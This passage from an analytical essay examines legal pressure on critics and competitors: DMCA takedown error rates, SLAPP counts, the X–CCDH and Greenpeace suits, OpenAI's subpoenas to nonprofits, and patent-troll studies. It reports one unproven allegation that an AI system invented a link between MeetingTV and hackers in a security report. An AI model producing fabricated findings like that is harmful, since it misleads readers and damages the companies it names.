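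Of the 108 million requests, 99.8% were for Google to remove a page from its web search results. Copyright owners sent only 7.5% of the sample themselves. Most of the rest came from trade associations and specialist contractors, whose software looks for copies and sends notices in bulk. The music industry accounted for 44% of the requests, adult entertainment 28%, and film and television 17%.

### What the automated notices got wrong

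In 4.2% of the requests, the reported page plainly did not match the work the sender was trying to protect. A contractor working for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of the HBO series *Girls*. Another HBO request, meant to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted the 280th page of a site's search results for "real estate agent". Some senders had also stopped checking their target lists. The contractor MarkMonitor sent 57,555 requests against four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012.

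Across the whole archive, 4.2% comes to about 4.5 million mismatched requests in six months. Urban and colleagues gave a range of 2 million to 7 million, but they used the margin of error for a share near 50%. The usual formula for a share this small gives roughly 3.6 million to 5.5 million.

Newspapers picked up a much larger figure, the share of requests that raised questions about their validity. The report put it at 28.4% and the peer-reviewed version at 31%, according to *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's catalogue of copyright research. The most common problem, in 10.6% of requests, was an address that led to a list of many works, so nobody could tell which one was the alleged copy. Another 4.6% failed to identify the copyrighted work. About 7.3% targeted material that might have been fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission,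 as in a remix or a review.

Only one of the 1,826 requests looked like an attack on a competitor, but the method was bad at detecting false requests. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not examine the material, usually because the page was gone, and they assumed that the request was valid. They would therefore often have counted a false request as valid if it had succeeded in getting the page removed.

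### Notices from individuals and small firms

Requests sent by the big studios' software dominate that sample, so Urban and colleagues drew a second one to see how other people use the system. It contained 1,732 requests, all about Google's image search. The copyright claimants nearly always sent their own requests, and most were individuals or small businesses. They often complained about social media posts, personal websites and blogs.

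Of these requests, 70.2% raised serious questions. One woman in Sweden, whom the report calls Ella Miller, had sent more than half of the sample. She used the copyright form against forum threads and blog posts that seem to have criticized her, though none of her complaints was really about copyright. She sent nearly a million requests across Google's services in six months, most of them labeled as other kinds of legal complaint. Miller said the posts were defamatory or threatening, and some of them may have been. Her case shows that one determined person without a special software contract can send as many complaints as a company.

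Without Miller, the share of doubtful requests falls to 36.8%. The two samples went wrong in different ways:

| Problem | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Page held a different work | 4.2% | not reported |
| Work or copy not clearly identified, or another formal defect | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint not properly about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
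| Sender probably not the copyright owner | not reported | 6.1% |
| Copyright probably expired or never existed | not reported | 1.0% |
| At least one problem | 31% | 36.8% |

The software made clerical mistakes, while people more often sent notices without a valid claim. Some people used copyright to protect their privacy, and a French theme park wanted an old image removed because it no longer matched the park's branding. Over half of the possible fair uses were on news sites.

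About 6% of the image requests concerned product photographs, and the sender and target of these requests usually sold the same kind of product. Copyright in a plain product photograph is weak but often exists, so many of these requests may be accurate claims made to hurt a competitor. They were far more common here than in the web search sample, which had a single suspicious request. The exact share is uncertain because the image sample came from only 197 senders, seven of whom accounted for 78% of it, so a few different senders could have changed the result a lot.

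### The rights-holders' objections

The report's critics have a strong case against generalizing its 30% figure. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* called it untrue that almost 30% of all takedown requests are problematic, because the study covered mainly notices to Google. A search engine only links to material, and the notices it receives may differ from those sent to hosts. Urban and colleagues had also warned against applying their percentages to all notices. Most of the hosts they interviewed got few notices and had people read them.

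A notice rated questionable may still have targeted real infringement. For example, a notice that points to a page listing forty films is sloppy, but every film on the page may be an illegal copy. The reviewers flagged possible fair use without doing the full legal analysis, which needs more facts than a notice contains. Even some of the clear mismatches did little harm. In one, a contractor for Paramount sent a notice about *An Officer and a Gentleman* that targeted a copy of *Anchorman*, which is also a Paramount film.

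Most of the targets were also unlikely to attract sympathy. About 70% of the requests in the main sample concerned torrent sites (which help users share files) or search engines for downloadable files. News sites, social media and personal websites together made up 0.9%, although the reviewers could not classify another 12.7%. Judging by those numbers, a bulk notice rarely affects a critic's blog, and someone trying to silence a critic would be unlikely to send one.

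Rights-holders complain that the system removes too little. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she had to spend "countless hours" trying to get pirated copies of her music taken down, mostly without success. Foreign sites can ignore notices. The Lumen study has no data on hosts that wrongly leave material up.

Google paid for part of the research through a gift to Karaganis's institute at Columbia University, and TorrentFreak predicted in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that the company would use the findings in its lobbying. The report disclosed the gift and said that no funder had directed the work or seen the results before publication.

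Urban and colleagues replied that they had often given senders the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They did so when pages had vanished, and they also accepted very vague descriptions of copyrighted works and did not count the 36.8% of requests that failed to name a specific owner. Google also withheld duplicates and some rejected requests from the archive, which probably hid more bad ones. The researchers agreed that many of the errors were minor, but thought the numbers "too high to dismiss as an acceptable cost of enforcement".

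The critics are right that 30% is a poor estimate of how many notices are wrong. The 4.2% figure is much harder to dismiss, and so is the image search sample, where pirate sites were a small share of the targets. Software also doesn't account for all the questionable notices. In 2006 Urban and the lawyer Laura Quilter studied 876 notices from the same archive, nearly all from a period when people wrote them individually, and found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31%.

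### How often Google complied

Google removed 97.5% of what people asked it to remove, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. Other companies that received many automated notices tended to remove even more, and some removed everything.

The two percentages together give a minimum for wrongful removals. Even if all of the 2.5% of requests that Google refused were mismatches, another 1.7% of all requests would be mismatches that succeeded, or about 1.8 million in six months. The true number is probably higher, since Google also refused requests for other reasons. However, the calculation assumes that the 97.5% compliance rate applies to those same six months.

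Targets did almost nothing to correct the errors, and neither sample contained a counter-notice. US law doesn't require a search engine to tell website owners when it removes a link to their site, so many never had the chance to object. Hosts must tell their customers about removals, but they also said in interviews that counter-notices were rare.

### Newer numbers from YouTube

YouTube publishes more recent figures on Content ID, a system that goes well beyond the DMCA. The software compares uploaded videos with files supplied by approved rights-holders. If they match, the rights-holder can block the video or take its advertising income. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that the number of claims rose 14% in a year. These claims made up 99.5% of YouTube's copyright actions, and all of them came from only 4,454 rights-holders. Anyone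 else can use a public web form, and about 296,000 people and companies did so.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the Content ID claims, or 0.51%, and 67% of those disputes ended in their favor. In 2021, YouTube had already pointed to the low level of disputes, in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. If every undisputed claim was correct, only about 0.35% of claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, 67% of claims, or about 1.7 billion, were wrong. The true rate must lie between these two figures, but the reports don't show where.

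There are good reasons to expect it to be near the low end. People who post a video know whether they used someone else's song, and those with a good defense are the most likely to object. But the lack of a dispute is only weak evidence that a claim is right. In over 90% of cases, rights-holders leave the video up and take the advertising income, so an uploader whose video earns forty cents has little reason to spend ten minutes on a dispute. Fear may keep others from disputing claims, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in a response described in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

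Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. Bad claims are more common on the form, which explains some of the gap. A claim made through the form also takes down the whole video, so the uploader has more reason to contest it. Dispute rates therefore depend on both how accurate the claims are and how much uploaders care about the outcome.

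A win for the uploader doesn't prove that a claim was wrong, either. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, covering the second half of 2023, says that uploaders also win when the claimant doesn't answer in time. Of the 10,698 claims from 2025 that reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up, fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. The claims may have been weak, or a lawsuit may cost far more than most videos are worth. To find the real error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of undisputed claims by hand, as the law students did with Lumen's notices.

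YouTube's figures give a rough estimate of how many notices are false. In 2025 its reviewers judged that more than 6% of removal requests through the web form were probably false claims of ownership. That is more than 160,000 requests, based on the number of appeals that TorrentFreak reports. The share was also above 6% in late 2023 and was 8.6% in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

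Some of those senders were surely honest, such as people who thought they owned a photograph because they appeared in it. But the count leaves out every false claim that fooled the reviewers, and every complaint from a real owner about a lawful use. YouTube also says that attempted abuse is more than ten times as common on the form as on its restricted tools. Who can use a rule may therefore affect how often it is abused, since a company that must apply for access, and can lose it, has more reason to be careful than someone who needs only an email address.

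### Backdated copies and false names

People who want to bury a news story have copied the article onto a blog, backdated the copy, and then told Google that the newspaper stole it. This can get past even a reviewer who compares the two pages, because the copy seems to be older.

In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of cases in which apparently fake complainants had used copyright claims to hide unfavorable articles from Google's results. Google reviewed its removals and restored more than 52,000 links. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that seemed to belong to an organized campaign using backdated copies of the targeted articles. In 2023 journalists working with the French organization Forbidden Stories reported on leaked files from Eliminalia, a Spanish company that clients paid to clean up their reputations online. Its methods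 included bogus copyright complaints.

These are the clearest known cases of notices aimed at critics, but almost none of them would stand out in a random sample, because the senders invent names and companies and the notices meet every formal requirement. Researchers found them by looking for patterns across thousands of notices, such as the same wording under many names. Researchers can use such patterns to show that a campaign exists, but not to estimate what share of all notices it makes up.

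The best-documented attack on competitors comes from a lawsuit that Google filed in November 2023 against Nguyen Van Duc, Pham Van Thien and unnamed associates (Google, 2023). Google accused them of creating at least 65 Google accounts and using them to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The defendants seemed to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and Google said they wanted to remove rival sellers from its search results. Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023) adds that they had posed as large companies and celebrities, and had claimed to represent Amazon in one notice about a T-shirt.

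The men, who apparently live in Vietnam, never answered the suit, and Google asked the court for a default judgment, according to a report on Movim. Nobody has therefore tested Google's allegations against a defense. If they are accurate, they fit the earlier formula for when a false claim is profitable. A new account is free, removing a rival may increase sales immediately, and a penalty from a California court means little to somebody who will never go there. Google had to bring the case itself because a seller who lost a few pages had neither the evidence from all 65 accounts nor much reason to pay for a lawsuit abroad.

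### The Claude Code takedown

Anthropic owned the copyright and had a legitimate grievance when it sent the notice of March 31, 2026, which led GitHub to disable about 8,100 projects. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the leaked code spanned nearly 2,000 files and that the company blamed human error in packaging the release.

Anthropic's notice concerned a project by a user called nirholas and named nearly 100 copies of it, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic's lawyers also stated that most copies infringed as much as the original did, which triggered GitHub's rule for large networks of copies. The projects named in the notice made up about 1% of those GitHub took down.

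GitHub had once tried to prevent this. In *A Better DMCA Process*, it told copyright owners to investigate and report each copy separately, because copies often differ a lot from the original. It also promised to split up networks to spare the copies that a notice didn't name. GitHub later made an exception for large networks. Anthropic had already used that exception a year earlier, when a notice that GitHub (2025) published took down a network of 438 projects.

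This time the network also included copies of Anthropic's public version, which suggests that GitHub's system had linked the leaked project to the official one. The developer Theo Browne lost a copy in which he had only edited a set of instructions for the assistant. PiunikaWeb reported that another user's copy contained only documentation, examples and similar files. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 8,100 contained leaked code.

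PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* describes Anthropic's quick retreat, which supports Cherny's explanation that the wider takedown was a mistake, since Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from angering its own users. The notice was still careless, because GitHub's wording requires the sender to swear to having reviewed a representative number of copies, and a proper review should have found some that contained only public code.

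The affected developers were lucky that the mistake was made by a well-known company that depends on programmers' goodwill. Thousands of them complained at once on social media, and when a sender retracts a notice, developers avoid the ten-business-day wait that follows a counter-notice. Larkfield would have had to wait, because it had only one project offline and its rival wanted it to stay that way.

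## Lawsuits, subpoenas and surveys of critics and researchers

SLAPPs are harder to count than takedown notices because plaintiffs don't label their lawsuits as SLAPPs. Researchers have to find each case and decide whether it qualifies.

### How many SLAPPs there are

The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of more than 110 non-governmental organizations, has published four counts of strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). Its newest report lists 1,303 suits filed in 43 countries between 2010 and 2024, 167 of them in 2024, according to SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*. In the 2023 figures, companies and businesspeople brought about 45% of the suits and politicians and officials about 36%, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. The most common subjects were corruption (36%) and the environment (16%).

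CASE says that SLAPPs are increasing. Agence Europe's *Number of SLAPPs against journalists continues to rise in Europe* gives CASE's figures as 27 for 2016, 85 for 2017 and 166 for 2023. But researchers compiled the cases up to 2021 after the fact, from what journalists and campaigners told them. People forget old lawsuits more easily than recent ones, so some of the increase may come from older cases that nobody remembered to report.

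The first count of suits for each year rose by less than 4% in two years, from 161 for 2022 to 166 for 2023 and 167 for 2024. First counts are the fairest comparison because each edition of the report also adds older suits that previous ones missed. Of the 254 cases new to the latest edition, 87 dated from before 2024. CASE also became stricter about excluding state censorship over those two years, which may hide some growth.

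*A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe*, by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), defines a SLAPP as a legal action threatened, started or pursued to harass or intimidate a target and restrict speech on a matter of public interest. It acknowledges that the label is "a value judgement", since outsiders can only infer the purpose from the circumstances. CASE finds cases by snowball sampling, in which member organizations and known targets lead it to more cases. Defendants themselves report many of the cases and tend to think the suits against them are abusive, and CASE's members campaign for laws against SLAPPs.

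CASE screens the reports using a flowchart of typical signs, and it left out 71 Armenian suits because it could not verify them. It also misses many cases, because a threat that frightens someone into deleting an article never reaches a court, and some people who are sued would rather not draw attention to it. The Croatian Journalists' Association has reported at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets in Croatia, more than half of CASE's total for all of Europe over 15 years. Many of the Croatian suits are probably ordinary libel cases, and the average claim is only about €4,500.

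The number of documented cases also depends on who is looking for them. Germany had 20 in 2024, one fewer than Italy, although it was not among the four countries that CASE singled out for 2023. An advice service for SLAPP targets opened there in May 2024 and has since helped in about 40 potential cases. German plaintiffs may well have behaved much as before, while more of their targets had someone to ask for help.

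First Amendment Watch, a free-speech group at New York University, made the first national count in the United States by searching for court decisions in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law. CJR's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025) reports that the group found 500 cases for 2024, 69 of them involving the media. Judges fully or partly dismissed two-thirds of the media cases and 49% of all cases, which implies a rate of about 46% for the non-media cases.

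This method spares researchers from guessing at motives, but it doesn't directly measure abuse. First Amendment Watch's *The SLAPP Back Initiative* calls SLAPPs "meritless actions", yet about half of the suits it counted survived. Some of the surviving suits may still have been meant to silence a critic, and some of the dismissed ones were probably sincere. The method also misses suits in states without an anti-SLAPP law, of which there were twelve when CJR wrote and ten by 2026. One suit it missed nearly bankrupted a small Wisconsin newspaper that had reported that a businessman used an anti-gay slur.

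The American count of 500 and the European count of 167 are not comparable. As *New SLAPP Back Initiative tracks cases against US publishers* explains, the American figure covers cases that courts decided in 2024, while CASE counts cases by the year they were filed. The American count will also rise whenever another state passes an anti-SLAPP law, even if nobody there files more suits.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

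In July 2023 X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X argued that the researchers had broken its terms of service by scraping (collecting posts with automated software), and did not sue for defamation.

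In a defamation case, X would have had to prove that the research was false and, because X is so prominent, that CCDH knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. A contract claim requires neither, so X could try to recover lost advertising money from CCDH even if the report was accurate, by claiming that CCDH had gathered the data improperly. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three other civil-liberties groups told the court that companies should not be able to use contract claims in this way, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

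In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed. The appeals judges seemed skeptical too, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned how X had arrived at contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

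A platform can have honest reasons to forbid scraping, such as protecting its users' data or limiting the load on its servers. The weak point in X's case was its claim for damages, because the lost advertising resulted from what CCDH published and would have been the same if CCDH had copied the posts by hand. The case matters for AI because people who test a chatbot also need an account and must accept the company's terms to get one.

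### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, which built the Dakota Access oil pipeline, first sued Greenpeace in August 2017 over protests led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. A federal judge dismissed that suit in 2019, and the company soon brought a similar one in North Dakota state court. It accused three Greenpeace organizations of helping organize illegal efforts to stop construction and of damaging its reputation. Greenpeace denies this and calls the suit a SLAPP, a label Energy Transfer rejects, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace ordered to pay USD660 million to Energy Transfer*.

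In March 2025 a jury sided with Energy Transfer on most of its claims against Greenpeace and awarded it about $667 million, which the judge later cut to $345 million. The final judgment is dated February 27, 2026 (Climate Case Chart, *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*). The judge refused a new trial on November 2, 2026, and Greenpeace will appeal, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace (2026) called the trial "error-filled".

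Delay now hurts the defendant because the judgment carries 11% interest from the day of the verdict, as News From The States reported. That is about $38 million a year. Simple interest had added roughly $62 million by the time the judge refused a new trial.

Whether this was a SLAPP depends on the definition. Energy Transfer won, so if a SLAPP must be meritless, the suit doesn't qualify unless the appeal succeeds. CASE's definition depends on the suit's purpose, and a company can have a valid claim and still pursue it for nine years mainly to make an example of someone. The verdict is strong evidence that the claims had some basis in North Dakota law, but we can learn little from it about why Energy Transfer brought them. The American database would miss the case because North Dakota had no anti-SLAPP law for the judge to cite.

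Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, has countersued in the Netherlands, in an early test of the European Union's 2024 directive against SLAPPs. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled that Greenpeace International could not keep pursuing most of that case while the American one continues, according to Beecher Local's *North Dakota Supreme Court sides with Energy Transfer in Greenpeace fight* (2026). A month later, *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that the Dutch case was moving forward anyway. Few targets could do the same, because the directive applies only to cross-border disputes, which CASE puts at 8.5% of its cases.

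### The OpenAI subpoenas

A company can also put legal pressure on a critic it has not sued. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and in a US federal case a lawyer for either side can send one to an outsider without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing, and the sender then has to drop the demand or ask the judge to enforce it. Until then, the recipient bears most of the cost, because they often have to hire a lawyer to work out which demands are valid.

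In 2025 OpenAI was trying to change from a nonprofit-controlled company into a more conventional business. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, had sued to stop it. Several nonprofits also opposed the change, including some that were working on AI legislation. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in connection with Musk's suit, according to Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

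Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, the California law on reporting AI incidents. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a highly critical blog post, reproduces all nine requests to Encode, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had published in the company's defense. Six of them concerned Musk, people or organizations that OpenAI suspected of working with him, or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader. OpenAI asked who had funded Encode, with the amounts and dates, and demanded every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure. It also wanted "All Documents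 and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said that this covered private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had published a long report on OpenAI and organized an open letter about the restructuring. A process server came to the Oklahoma home of its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, while he was away. OpenAI sought the names of all the group's funders and everything it had on the restructuring. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to. He told Field that if Musk were funding the group, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it," as it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

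Few of the recipients have said publicly how the demands ended.

| Recipient | What OpenAI asked for | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and Nathan Calvin | Nine requests, including everything on SB 53 | Encode objected and handed over nothing; OpenAI never replied |
| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston | All funders; everything on OpenAI's governance and restructuring | Johnston had avoided handing over the full set by October 2025 |
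| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring | Not reported |
| San Francisco Foundation | Its links to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure | Not reported |
| Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark | "Quite broad" requests, according to the institute | Not reported |
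| Ekō; Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Details not reported | Not reported |

Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, confirms that Encode heard nothing more after it refused. This is consistent with Kwon's account, which says that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the evidence-gathering stage of the case was over. OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped the matter without asking a judge to enforce the subpoena, at least in Encode's case.

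OpenAI said it was looking for evidence of Musk's money. Kwon argued that a safety group siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", and that subpoenas are routine once an outsider joins a legal fight. He said the word "all" was standard language that the two sides' lawyers would normally negotiate down. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to fit the bill with other standards. The suspicion about Musk had some basis in at least one case. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for research on AI safety, and OpenAI named the institute in its requests to Encode.

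This explanation accounts for the six narrower requests but doesn't work well for the one on SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Kwon himself wrote that the company had been asking who paid for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill, so the request can't have been just a careless use of "all". The explanation also doesn't account for the subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation, which says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

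In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering that permission because of how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

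None of this proves that OpenAI meant to silence anyone. Companies in large lawsuits often ask for far more than they need, and OpenAI was fighting a rich and determined opponent. Calvin and Johnston believe the aim was intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Johnston also suggested the company wanted to bury his group in paperwork just before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided on the restructuring. Whatever the motive, the subpoenas were a burden. Calvin said that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that the episode was the most stressful period of his working life.

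The lasting damage to The Midas Project came from insurers. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers can reject a group for attracting subpoenas, whether or not the subpoenas are justified, so even one that produces no documents can make a critic's next legal problem more expensive.

The subpoenas did not stop Encode, and SB 53 became law. But Calvin said nothing about the SB 53 request until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want the debate to be about a fight between Encode and OpenAI. A group that gave in would probably not have told a reporter, so the known cases are likely the ones where pressure worked least.

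### A company with a real grievance

Suits against researchers are not always attempts to suppress accurate findings. On December 30, 2025, Koi Security, which looks for malicious software, published a report on a Chinese hacking operation and listed a web domain belonging to MeetingTV, a small videoconferencing company. MeetingTV asked Koi for a correction. On February 12, Koi removed the domain and wrote that it had found "no evidence" of any connection to the hackers.

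The correction did not undo the harm, because security companies copy each other's lists of dangerous websites and block what is on them. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, said that most of the security companies he contacted either didn't answer or wouldn't unblock MeetingTV. MeetingTV sued Koi in March 2026 and later added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi in April, as a defendant. By early June some of the security companies had lowered their warnings, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*.

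Blocking too much is safer for these companies than blocking too little, just as removing too much is safer for hosts. The target of a block has even less protection than the target of a removal, because there are hundreds of lists and no standard counter-notice. MeetingTV asked for a correction before going to court, as a sensible complainant should.

Koi argues in its defense that cybersecurity research is protected speech and that its report never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. It adds that others may have blocked MeetingTV because of old complaints or a separate warning from the security firm Proofpoint. MeetingTV's allegation that an AI system invented the link is still a guess, since none of its court filings contain direct evidence of it. Koi had asked the court to dismiss the original complaint and was due to answer an amended one by June 30.

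A quick way to end suits against researchers, such as an anti-SLAPP motion, could also end a suit like this before anyone found out how the error happened. But if researchers had to pay damages for every honest mistake, they would publish fewer warnings, including accurate ones.

### What people say they would do

Court records leave out everyone who kept quiet to avoid a dispute, so researchers have surveyed people instead. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several kinds of legal pressure, including a notice that a site had removed their post because of a copyright complaint. Many said they would be warier of posting afterwards, which may be one reason counter-notices are so rare.

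The people in that survey were responding to a hypothetical notice. Security researchers have more experience of legal threats. In a 2016 survey by a group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had convened, 60% of the researchers saw possible legal action as a reason not to work with a company when reporting a flaw. Some of them may have worked with the company anyway or published the flaw without telling it, so 60% is not the share who stayed silent.

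In September 2023, two months after X sued CCDH, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 social media researchers at the request of Reuters. They reported that 30 projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, which would have stopped many of these projects even if it had never sued anyone. The survey can't separate the effect of the lawsuit threat from the effect of losing free data.

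There is less evidence on AI researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage outside safety testing, because the companies can suspend a tester's account or threaten legal action. They reported that some researchers feared this, and they called for legal protection for good-faith testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The signatures show that the worry is common among people who care about the issue, but not how many tests it has prevented.

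These surveys are most reliable for comparisons. If the same people say that a personal legal threat would deter them more than a general law, the ranking is probably right even if they exaggerate both. The percentages are less reliable. They can be inflated because people can say they would be more careful without following through, and because people with a grievance are more likely to answer. But a survey of security researchers can also understate the effect, since it misses anyone who left the field after a legal threat. Some of the people who become more cautious after a copyright notice were posting pirated films, which the law is meant to discourage.

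Records of behavior avoid some of these problems. In another study, Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the US government's mass surveillance programs. A similar measure for AI testing would be hard to build because companies rarely know why the owners of banned accounts were using the model, and a test that a researcher decided not to run leaves no record.

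## Patent suits, copyright suits and petitions against competitors

Lawsuits between companies leave records, unlike the safety tests that researchers decide not to run, and US patent suits leave some of the best. Many of the plaintiffs are non-practicing entities, which own patents but make no products and earn their money from license fees and damages. Critics call them patent trolls. Because they sell nothing, they gain no customers when a defendant gets into trouble, and they usually just want to be paid. However, some companies have used them against competitors.

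### Whom patent trolls sue

Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls*, studied US patent suits from 2005 to 2015 using court records collected by RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation. The records covered 21,300 actions by non-practicing entities and, as a comparison group, 19,621 by companies that make products. The researchers matched the defendants with the accounts of publicly traded companies to find out what made a company likely to be sued.

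In an average year, 8.6% of the companies faced a suit from a non-practicing entity. The best predictor was cash. After adjusting for size, research spending and other differences, a company with one standard deviation more cash than average had a 16% chance of being sued. That is nearly double the average rate, but the difference in cash is very large, about $4.9 billion compared with an average of $579 million. The paper also says that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cash (from $10 million to $167 million) adds more than 14 percentage points to the chance of a suit. The paper's coefficient gives an increase of less than one point, so the calculation seems to be missing a step.

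At companies with several divisions, profits in divisions that had no use for the patent predicted suits almost as well as profits in the divisions accused of copying it. Non-practicing entities were also 19% more likely to sue companies busy with other lawsuits.

| | Non-practicing entities | Companies that make products |
|---|---|---|
| More cash makes a suit more likely | Yes | No |
| Average number of times they sue on each patent | 13.0 | 2.8 |
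| Share of cases in eastern Texas, where courts have a reputation for favoring plaintiffs | 43% | 7% |

Cohen and colleagues could not observe whether any defendant had infringed a patent, and they said that no single result proved opportunism. Together, though, the results look a lot like the nuisance suits that Rosenberg and Shavell described. The focus on cash came entirely from firms that specialize in asserting patents, not from small inventors who sued on their own behalf.

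Cohen and colleagues measured the damage by comparing 1,929 instances in which the target settled or lost with 533 in which the target won or the case was dismissed. Companies that settled or lost went on to spend roughly 20% less on research than the others. Research spending in the two groups had moved in similar ways before the suits, which makes the comparison more believable. But settling is a choice, and a company that has already lost interest in a technology has less reason to fight for it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that an unmeasured factor could explain both the settlement and the drop in spending. They found no such drop after suits by companies that make products, but only 38 of those suits ended in the target's favor, too few to conclude much from.

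### The case for patent trolls

Haber and Werfel (2015), in *Why Do Inventors Sell to Patent Trolls?*, argued that an inventor with a good patent but little money can't credibly threaten to sue a manufacturer, because they may be unable to pay the upfront costs. The manufacturer can then copy the invention for free. Selling the patent to a specialist in patent enforcement gets the inventor some money and gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for a license.

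*The Patent Troll* (Abrams, Akcigit and colleagues, 2019) tested whether large non-practicing entities act as useful middlemen, using prices and licensing records that the entities supplied for tens of thousands of patents. The data run from 1987 to 2014, according to ProMarket's *Are Patent Trolls Stick-Up Artists or Just Benign Middlemen?* The entities bought mostly from small firms and tended to buy patents that fitted poorly with the seller's business, as a useful middleman would. But other inventors cited a patent less often after one of these entities acquired it, which suggests that inventors avoided building on it.

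Abrams and colleagues then used a model to estimate the overall effect of patent trolls on innovation. In the model, trolls help if most infringers are companies that do no inventing themselves, because trolls make them pay, but hurt if most infringers are innovative companies, because those companies invest less. The data came from a few large firms that agreed to share it, and they warned against treating it as representative.

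The defense of patent trolls depends heavily on how much of the money reaches inventors. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist James Bessen and others that inventors receive about five cents of each dollar companies pay to non-practicing entities. They also found no increase in patents by individual inventors in the fields with the most suits. The defense is a good reason not to ban the sale of patents, but it doesn't seem strong enough to justify how the large firms choose their targets.

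### Selling a patent to someone who will sue a rival

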